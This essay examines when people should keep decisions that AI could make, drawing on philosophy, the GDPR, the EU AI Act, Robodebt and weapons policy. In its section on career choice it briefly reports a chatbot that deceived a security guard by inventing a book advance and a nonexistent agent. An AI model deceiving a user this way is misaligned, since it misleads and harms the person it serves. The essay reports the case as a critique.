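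But she may want several different things. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci with distinguishing four kinds of gap: nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain the decision to the person it harmed, no official can account for it in public, or nobody accepted a duty to prevent the harm. Only the first is hard to avoid. A hospital can name someone who must explain its software's decisions, publish the error rates and look for faults. It can also pay compensation even if nobody is to blame.

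*The Start Button Problem* (2025) observes that philosophers still disagree about blame itself. But when a careful doctor makes a reasonable judgement that turns out badly, nobody deserves blame either. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to settle who has which duties before the software is used, but a weaker reason for humans to keep the decision.

### People who absorb the blame

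Organisations often try to close the gap by giving a person the final say. Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that this person may become a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system may take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes a report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the phrase and added that people who supervise such systems may understandably be reluctant to intervene.

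Berber suggests that blame is one reason people are reluctant to override AI. If a doctor overrides software that is usually right and she turns out to be wrong, people may blame her more than if she had never had the software, so it is safer for her to agree with it even when she has doubts.

The skin clinic's dermatologist is in a similar position, since she signs a list she has no time to check. Her signature lets patients blame her for decisions she didn't make. The hospital could give her more time or, since it arranged her work that way, accept responsibility for the decisions she can't check.

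### Meaningful human control

If a signature isn't enough, people need another way to tell whether they control a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise that they are responsible for its effects.

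The clinic's software meets the tracking condition if its list changes when the staff give more weight to pain or when a letter mentions an immunosuppressant. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the head of the clinic chose the weights, knows how the software tends to fail and accepts responsibility for it. The dermatologist's signature doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, and the software could meet both even if it sent out the list unsigned.

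Meaningful human control therefore requires people to set the purposes and limits and to remain responsible, but not to make each decision. The tracking condition becomes easier to meet as AI improves, because it is partly a test of competence. But even a perfect system would fail the tracing condition if nobody understood the system.

The conditions also don't specify whose reasons are relevant. A hospital manager might want the list to favour patients who are cheap to treat, and software could respond to that reason perfectly. People would then control the system but still wrong the patients, so patients are entitled to more than human control.

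### The duty to decide in person

Susienka argues that judges, doctors and citizens sometimes owe others a human decision, even if AI would reach the same one. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison has a duty, as a judge, to show him what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called "recognition respect", the respect we owe people simply as persons. Susienka thinks this requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision by endorsing it for this particular man, aware of what it will mean for his life. A judge who merely reports a program's sentence hasn't done this, and the program can't do it either, since it has no self-awareness and doesn't share his vulnerability.

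Susienka thinks that handing over such decisions also degrades the people who do it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may ask whether the law should be so harsh, and she may stop asking if software imposes it. Citizens have a similar responsibility for their society. If a program worked out their interests from their data and acted on those interests for them, they might come to feel they had nothing to contribute.

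Susienka objects that AI judges someone by statistics about people like him, when he deserves a judgement about his own case. But doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients, and they are right to. A good doctor is also willing to notice how this patient differs and to change her mind. A judge who gets through 60 cases in three hours has three minutes for each, and may not have time to notice such differences. Susienka's argument shows that people deserve attention, which a human decision makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

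The argument is most convincing when the person and the AI would decide equally well, because recognition then only takes more time. It is weaker when the human judge makes more mistakes. A man who spends an extra year in prison because of a judge's error might reasonably have preferred less recognition and a better decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that flaws in human judgement don't by themselves justify replacing it, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is fair, but it isn't enough on its own to justify keeping a person who decides much worse than the AI.

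Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she wouldn't stop people from having an AI judge if they want one, perhaps because human courts have treated them unfairly. She would have the public decide which cases to protect.

### Should there be a right to a human decision?

If some people owe others a human decision, those others may have a right to demand it. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right, which many governments have endorsed. A person could appeal an AI's decision to a human reviewer, opt for a human decision instead, or rely on a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions. The paper also warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear. The clinic's signed list is an example of this.

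In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a human decide, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of such a right. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because somebody took the trouble to look. Huq argues that we should count all the mistakes a human reviewer would correct and create, even though Taylor's case seems to show why everyone needs access to one. He expects that who appeals will depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on whether the original decision was wrong.

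Letting a person review an AI's decisions could add more mistakes than it corrects. In an invented example, a program refuses 1,000 applicants for housing, 100 of them wrongly. One in five applicants in each group appeals, so the reviewer sees 20 wrong refusals and 180 correct ones. She reverses 70 per cent of the wrong refusals and 20 per cent of the correct ones, which corrects 14 mistakes and makes 36 new ones. Each new mistake may take a home from someone who needs it more.

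Huq also notes that after the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines (a kind of simple algorithm) in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply and in some places almost doubled. He doubts, too, that human decisions are always more dignified. A defendant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine his faults in public, and the stranger may dislike him.

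Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. This right would protect fair procedure, privacy and equality. Governments would test and repair the whole system instead of reviewing its decisions one by one. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, shares some of his doubts. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more strongly on a human as the stakes rise, despite considerable evidence that AI works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

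Huq is right that one sympathetic case can't show that human review reduces mistakes. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. In the housing example, the reviewer still does more good than harm if wrongly refusing an applicant is more than about 2.6 times (36/14) as bad as wrongly accepting one. Testing the whole system would also do little to help Taylor unless she could report that her record was wrong.

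She might not need a person for that. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that AI has changed dramatically since Huq wrote. A language model can now take in an applicant's explanation, which a program with a fixed list of inputs could not. However, Huq would not use machines for ethical or morally charged judgements, which include much of what Susienka wants to protect. The two disagree most about routine decisions such as welfare claims.

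### Reasons from accountable people

Governments can take away people's liberty or income without their consent. One common view is that a government may do this only if it can justify its decisions to those people, and if they can hold officials accountable when the justification is bad. They can question an official in court, publicise what she did, or vote out the politicians who appointed her. A program can produce a justification, but it doesn't hold an office that it could be removed from, and it has made no promise to the public.

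Having an official sign off on an AI's decision doesn't solve the problem if the reasons aren't her own. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. Software would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or changing a claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation, and the agency would investigate any revisions. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

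A referee who reads 250 words a minute can read 1,250 words in five minutes, but an hour-long hearing might produce a transcript of 9,000. Unless she attended the hearing, she would be signing reasons she had no time to check. She would also know that only a revision leads to an investigation. A claimant who lost would receive written reasons and the name of a responsible official, but that official might not be able to say why he lost.

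Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. Trial judges reject objections without explanation, and legislatures pass laws that nobody has adequately justified. He also argues that machine decisions have human reasons behind them, because designers choose the system's purpose and data in advance.

Those reasons explain the general policy, and may explain why the software counts a missed interview against a claimant, but they don't explain why a woman should lose her benefits when she missed hers because she was in labour. She needs someone who can consider that fact, change the result and defend the decision in public. This is a good argument for an accountable official with enough time to hear her objection. That official doesn't have to make the first decision in every case, and most claimants would probably rather have their money sooner.

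### The value of choosing for oneself

The arguments so far are mostly about protecting people from other people's delegations. People may also have reasons to keep decisions that are entirely their own. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three kinds of value in a choice. Its instrumental value comes from getting a better result, as when a diner orders for herself because she knows what she likes. Its representative value comes from expressing the chooser's own taste or feelings, which is why a man might want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself even if a friend would pick a nicer one. Its symbolic value comes from what it implies about the chooser's standing. If someone else chooses a woman's clothes while other adults choose their own, people may conclude that she isn't competent.

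Better AI weakens only the instrumental reason for making a choice oneself. If an assistant predicted the diner's tastes perfectly, she would lose nothing by letting it order. But an anniversary present picked by the assistant would still reveal less about the husband than one he chose himself, however much his wife liked it.

John Danaher raised a broader concern in 2019, which Berber summarises, that people would become mere "moral patients", who receive the benefits and harms of decisions but no longer make them. If AI took over most work, people would lose one of the main places where they develop and use moral virtues. If they kept their jobs but merely approved what a system recommended, he thought they would be "rubber-stamping" decisions, with minimal agency. Berber adds that people may welcome giving up hard moral decisions, which are stressful and bring the risk of guilt.

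*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025) gives a Catholic account of agency, written by theologians, philosophers and ethicists in the Holy See's AI research group. It relates agency to the belief that God made people in his image, with intellect, free will and a duty to care for the world. The book distinguishes between freedom from interference and "freedom for excellence", the freedom to live well with others and to love God. Acting well in this sense takes virtues, which people have to develop. The book also draws on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself.

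Scherz and Green's group welcomes some uses of AI, including translation apps, programs that read text aloud to blind people and tools that speed up medical research. It doesn't value a choice simply because a person made it, as a defender of free choice might. An assistant that helped a man waste his life as he wished would respect his freedom from interference without helping him to flourish. People who don't share the group's faith can still accept that we become fair or brave partly through practice. But then it matters how much practice AI takes away. Someone whose software handles her paperwork may have more time to practise kindness.

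### Berber's dilemma

Berber asks whether people should give up their moral agency if doing so would reduce evil in the world. She compares this with the old theological question of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga defended the answer that God gave people free will, whose value outweighs the evil they do with it. Berber then imagines AI systems that make fewer moral mistakes than people, or none. If everybody followed these systems, there would be less evil, but people would no longer act as moral agents. Their world would be much like the one without free will that God, on this view, chose not to create.

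Berber acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because people who stop making moral decisions could start again. She considers three options. People could accept the loss of agency, as they already do to some extent when they let courts settle their disputes instead of taking revenge. They could give up the systems and lose the lives the systems would save. Or they could use AI as an adviser and keep the final decision. She finds this last option the most attractive in theory, but worries that people may not understand the advice and that supervision could take time that patients don't have.

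She suggests deciding area by area. People might accept automated decisions where they would save hundreds of lives and refuse them where they would only make money. She leaves open whether any benefit is large enough to outweigh the loss of agency.

Whether people should keep a decision that AI makes better should depend on who bears the harm. A doctor who insisted on making a decision herself, knowing that more patients would die as a result, would be putting her moral agency above their lives. Critics of the free-will defence similarly object that it justifies letting victims suffer for the sake of the offender's freedom. The case for letting a person decide is stronger when she bears most of the consequences herself.

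The dilemma is also less severe than it looks unless people delegate nearly all their decisions. A doctor who relies on software because it saves more patients has made a good moral decision. People would still have to decide what counts as evil before they could judge whether a system reduced it.

### Delegation that people can take back

In 2019, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed the more permissive principle that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make. Under this principle, people may hand over other decisions for a good reason, such as a better result, as long as they can later "decide to decide again". On this view, delegation can be an exercise of freedom. John Stuart Mill drew a similar limit in 1859, arguing that a free person may not sell himself into slavery because he would give up the freedom that justifies letting him choose.

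People have to be able to take a decision back in practice. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* compares the use of AI with medical and social research, in which participants can nearly always withdraw their consent at any time. It argues that people now adopt AI partly because they fear being left behind, and that technology companies' push for AI limits people's autonomy. A patient may have the right to refuse the clinic's software, but this won't help her if no person can assess her letter instead. Some results are also permanent. If an AI agent has already sold someone's house, the owner can stop it from selling anything else but may not get the house back. People need a chance to reconsider such decisions before the agent acts.

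A person can also give up only her own rights. A judge who lets software choose a sentence can take the power back the next day, but the prisoner never agreed to this. He might waive his own claim to recognition by asking for an AI judge, as Susienka would allow, but not the public's claim that accountable people should control how the state punishes. Revocable delegation is therefore a good rule for a person's own affairs, but it isn't enough when judges, doctors and officials decide for others.

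### A prison sentence

Software that predicts better than any judge whether an offender will commit another crime would not necessarily be better at sentencing. A sentence also has to fit the seriousness of the crime, and nobody can check later whether an offender deserved the four years he got. Huq would exclude machines from this kind of morally charged judgement. Because the offender may lose years of his life, he also has a strong claim to recognition. The public has a strong claim to reasons, since the state imprisons him in the public's name.

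Human judges have serious faults, though. Huq cites research suggesting that a US defendant could receive a sentence six months longer simply because his case went to a harsh judge. Risk scores can also be unfair. Susienka points out that COMPAS, a program that US courts have used, was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as dangerous and white defendants as safe, although its owner disputes many of the criticisms.

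A court could use software to estimate the risk and show what sentences similar offenders received. The judge would hear the offender, choose the sentence and explain publicly why it was longer or shorter than usual. This would make arbitrary differences easier to see without letting the software decide how much punishment someone deserves. But if the judge had only five minutes for each case, the arrangement would protect very little of what Susienka values.

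### A medical triage

Emergency department staff have to decide whom to treat first. Suppose 12 in every 10,000 patients die because they waited too long, and software would reduce this to 8. If staff kept making the decision, four more patients in every 10,000 would die, and it is hard to think of anything those four would receive in return that could justify this. A nurse can still speak to the patients, explain the wait and notice when someone gets worse, even if she didn't choose the order. Susienka concentrates on decisions less urgent than those made by weapons or self-driving cars, so her argument has less force in an emergency department.

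People should still choose the rule that the software follows. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients immediately. Immediate treatment would raise the first patient's chance of survival from zero to 20 per cent, and the second's from 50 to 90 per cent. A rule that puts the sickest first favours the first patient, while a rule that saves the most lives favours the second. Better predictions can't settle which rule to use. The hospital should choose one openly and answer for the results, so that the nurse on duty doesn't take the blame.

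Some triage decisions leave more time. If a hospital has too few ventilators and plans to take one away from a dying man, his family will want to know why. A doctor can examine him, consider the software's forecast, make the decision and explain it to them. The arguments from dignity and accountability are much stronger in this case, and another patient probably won't die because the doctor took time to listen to the family.

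### A choice of career

A young woman choosing between nursing and carpentry does not owe it to anyone else to make the choice herself, and no public official has to justify the result. Nobody has the right to stop her from letting an assistant choose for her, so whether she should keep the decision depends on what she would lose by handing it over.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, answers with a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person "opts" when she knowingly gives up one future for another that will change her. She "drifts" when she ends up in a future through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. If an assistant ranks nursing first among a woman's options and she applies, she appears to have opted, but she may never have asked why it ranked nursing first or what she was giving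 up.

Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems for months, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. An accurate system wouldn't have deceived him. Ji's more ordinary case is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs she hopes to get.

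Friends, parents and careers advisers can lead people to drift too, and Ji doesn't measure whether AI does so more often. Ji also accepts that a life someone drifted into may turn out well. But Ji uses another argument, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, that would apply even to an excellent assistant. Some experiences change what a person values. An assistant might correctly predict that the woman will be happy as a nurse, because nursing will change what she cares about, but she would still have to decide whether she wants to become that person.

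Her forecast may be no better than the assistant's, so the argument for leaving the choice to her doesn't depend on her being more capable. She could sensibly let the assistant find courses she has never heard of and estimate her chances of getting in. Before applying, she could also spend two weeks on a hospital ward and two in a workshop, then ask herself what she would miss about whichever career she turned down.

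## What do laws and public bodies require?

No law stops the young woman from letting an assistant choose her career. Laws on automated decisions mostly apply when an organisation uses software to make a decision about someone, such as whether to lend them money, employ them or pay them a benefit. Lawmakers may want people to decide because AI is less capable. If so, they would require a person wherever software performed badly and drop the requirement once it improved. Alternatively, the law may respond mainly to a decision's stakes and effects, however intelligent the system is. We can test this by looking at what triggers each rule, what a person must be able to do, and whether a better system would be exempt.

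### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, calls Article 22 a general prohibition and connects it with human dignity, because it protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision.

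Under the exceptions in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, an organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

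Whether Article 22 applies to a decision doesn't depend on the software's accuracy. A bank would need an exception even if its software never made a mistake. Under the preamble, organisations should use appropriate statistical methods and reduce errors, but doing so doesn't take a decision outside Article 22.

Organisations could try to get round the word "solely" by having a person approve every decision, but European data protection regulators partly ruled this out in guidance they adopted in 2018. Under the guidance, token approval isn't enough, and human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

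The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that EU governments want to amend the GDPR. The European Commission's original proposal would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

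### When a score becomes a decision

A company can also avoid responsibility by splitting a decision in two. A German lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

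If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had little protection from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making a decision, so Article 22 wouldn't have applied to it. The lender had made a decision but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

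Under the judgment, whoever settles the outcome is the decider, even if someone else has the formal authority. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. This helps describe who does what, but SCHUFA's score was a prediction that worked as a decision because lenders hardly ever departed from it. By the same reasoning, the skin clinic's software decides the 114 places that the dermatologist signs without reading.

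The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 60 might not, especially if its staff look at other facts and can explain why they accepted the other 40.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The contract cost about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. The explanation doesn't get her a human decision, but it does help her contest the automated one.

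### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The old test restricted decisions that had a significant effect and no human involvement, as described in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that the old article no longer applies in the UK.

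The new articles are stricter about what counts as a human decision. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there was no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it, and organisations have to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

But the new articles permit more automation. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it automates a significant decision. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore refuse an applicant automatically, provided she can reach a person afterwards.

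This saves staff time on decisions that nobody disputes, but it leaves the person who loses to seek a review. Someone who doesn't understand the letter or is too ill to reply may never reach the human reviewer. As Huq warned, the people who appeal are not necessarily the ones the software has wronged.

The skin clinic would face a stricter rule because it uses health data. The new articles still forbid solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, unless the patient explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Deciding whether someone with a possible melanoma gets an early appointment is probably significant. The clinic therefore needs to know whether the dermatologist is meaningfully involved, which would be hard to argue for the letters she doesn't read. The clinic might strengthen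 its legal position by giving her more time, but not by improving the software.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR mostly governs the organisation that makes the decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts with the company that builds the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which mainly means AI for listed purposes or AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. Those purposes include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, welfare benefits and the triage of emergency patients.

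A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for problems, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The developer must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

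These duties address several of the failures found in the oversight experiments, but a right to override the system doesn't make a person good at judging when to do it. The Act also sets no minimum time for each case. A hospital could give the dermatologist a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, and still give her one hour to read 120 letters.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera with a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt police and border officials if they consider the rule disproportionate. The second check adds less protection if both people tend to misjudge the same faces.

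Capability affects these requirements in two ways. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, so a very inaccurate one may be unlawful. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. But even an excellent hiring program needs oversight, because hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. A modest program may be exempt if it only performs a narrow task, such as sorting files by subject, although no program on the list is exempt if it profiles people.

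None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. An EU clinic whose ranking software counts as a medical device may have until August 2028 to comply.

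### Firing by software in California

In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban applies even if an employer can show that its software has judged employees more fairly than their managers have.

How much this protects her depends on how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI "alone". An earlier, broader bill would have required an employer that relied mainly on software to discipline or fire someone to have a human reviewer gather other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the employee's work. Without other evidence, a manager can do little except agree with the software's score or guess. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

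California's privacy regulator has a similar test, which companies must meet from January 2027. Its rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about someone's job, housing, credit, education or health care without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The dermatologist would meet the first and last requirements for every letter, but she analyses only six of them.

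### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with software that needed almost no intelligence. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only yearly figures. The software compared tax records with welfare records. If they didn't match and the recipient didn't supply enough evidence to explain why, it divided the yearly income evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt.

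For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and receive benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year would be A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the software would use that average to calculate that she had received A$175 too much each fortnight (0.5 × 350) and owed A$2,275, when she actually owed nothing.

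The arithmetic was correct, but an average doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch would often ask employers for the missing details. Under the new scheme, the department expected recipients to find them, sometimes from payslips several years old. The department had investigated about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week.

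In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money and settled the case, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet gave the impression that no new law was needed. Holmes also heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. She recommended that the government create a clear legal framework for automated decisions, give people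 an easy way to challenge them, publish the rules so that experts could examine them, and have a body audit the systems.

Robodebt is strong evidence against using intelligence as the test for when people need protection. The program had very little intelligence and divided annual income by 26. The department needed a lawful rule and evidence of people's income in each fortnight, not a cleverer program. A much more capable system with the same instructions could have demanded the same false debts in more persuasive letters.

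Adding a person wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Australian law already treated a computer's decision on social security as the decision of the responsible official. An official who approved each debt using the same average would have made the same mistake. To avoid it, she would have had to contact the employer, as officials had done before, and be allowed to find that there was no debt.

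The AI Act might not cover a scheme like this in Europe. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and could cover a spreadsheet, which makes more sense for the person who receives the bill.

### Rules on the use of force

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, even though weapons have the highest stakes. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

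The appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and for how long to switch a system on, without seeing each target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some from this review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, which may leave a person only seconds to react.

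The rules apply to any weapon that can select and attack targets without further help, which even a fairly simple defensive gun can do. Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works as commanders expect, even against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that passes these tests must still allow human judgement.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made no exception for an AI system that became better than humans at judging an attack. But their statement isn't a treaty, and it didn't set up any inspections.

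It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI chose which warnings reached the president and gave him six minutes to respond, he would still make the decision, but the AI would have controlled much of what he knew. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review covers more of the process. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

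UN talks on autonomous weapons have been slower. In 2023 governments asked a group of experts in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its working text described these weapons much as the US directive does, and called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions aren't binding.

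In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that governments ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people, however accurate they become. The first ban is partly an objection to the weapons' capability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he repeated his support for a ban in November and warned that only two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

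### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued openly about who should set such limits. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

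The company gave different kinds of reasons for its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough for such weapons, but he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. This argument rests on a capability threshold, so it would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. Better AI strengthens that objection, because a more capable system can watch more people.

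The Pentagon's main argument was that the law and the military chain of command, rather than a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. This is a serious argument about authority rather than capability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the law leaves many questions about use unsettled. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass review. If no statute forbids a use, the supplier's contract may be one of the few remaining limits on it.

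Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* mentions the dispute as a reminder of what is at stake when people decide how to relate to AI. It also quotes Isam Faik, a professor of digital innovation, who warns that shifting power to machines may in fact shift it to the people behind them. Both sides in the dispute wanted people to remain in control but disagreed about whether those people should be Anthropic's managers or the department's officials.

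### How well the hypothesis holds up

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must be able to do | Whether capability matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Intervene, hear objections and reconsider | Not to the trigger |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene afterwards if the person asks | Not to the trigger |
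| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use of AI | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | As a minimum standard |
| California's ban | A decision to fire someone | Take part in the decision | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous functions | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | As a minimum standard |
| US-China statement | The use of nuclear weapons | Control the decision | No |

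None of these rules ends the duty to involve a person once the system becomes better than people, and none compares AI with an animal or a child. This is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis that law responds mainly to stakes and effects than for the alternative. Where capability matters, lawmakers usually set a minimum that the system must meet and still require human oversight.

High stakes alone don't explain these rules, though. Article 22 doesn't apply when a bank manager refuses a loan on a hunch, even if the refusal does as much damage as one from software. A soldier can attack without the senior review that an autonomous weapon needs. Other laws govern the manager and the soldier, but these extra rules apply because a machine is making the decision or could make it. The law therefore addresses the combination of a serious effect and the lack of a person who answers for it.

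### Capability as a reason for more control

Some newer rules depend on capability, but they are stricter for more capable models. Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. Unlike Article 14, these duties don't require a person to oversee individual decisions.

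*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, later called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he fears that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people can't fully understand.

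This is almost the reverse of the comparison with a cat, because Burnham wants people in control in case AI becomes too capable, and "always" rules out handing over control once it does. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes a milder version, which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop. Under these non-binding principles, humans keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, so the test is how much is at stake.

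The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers combine the two approaches. On 16 November 2026, its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its European Group on Ethics published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI's speed and its reach into every part of life make it exceptional, and that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. They note that systems are becoming more capable and autonomous, and people more dependent on them.

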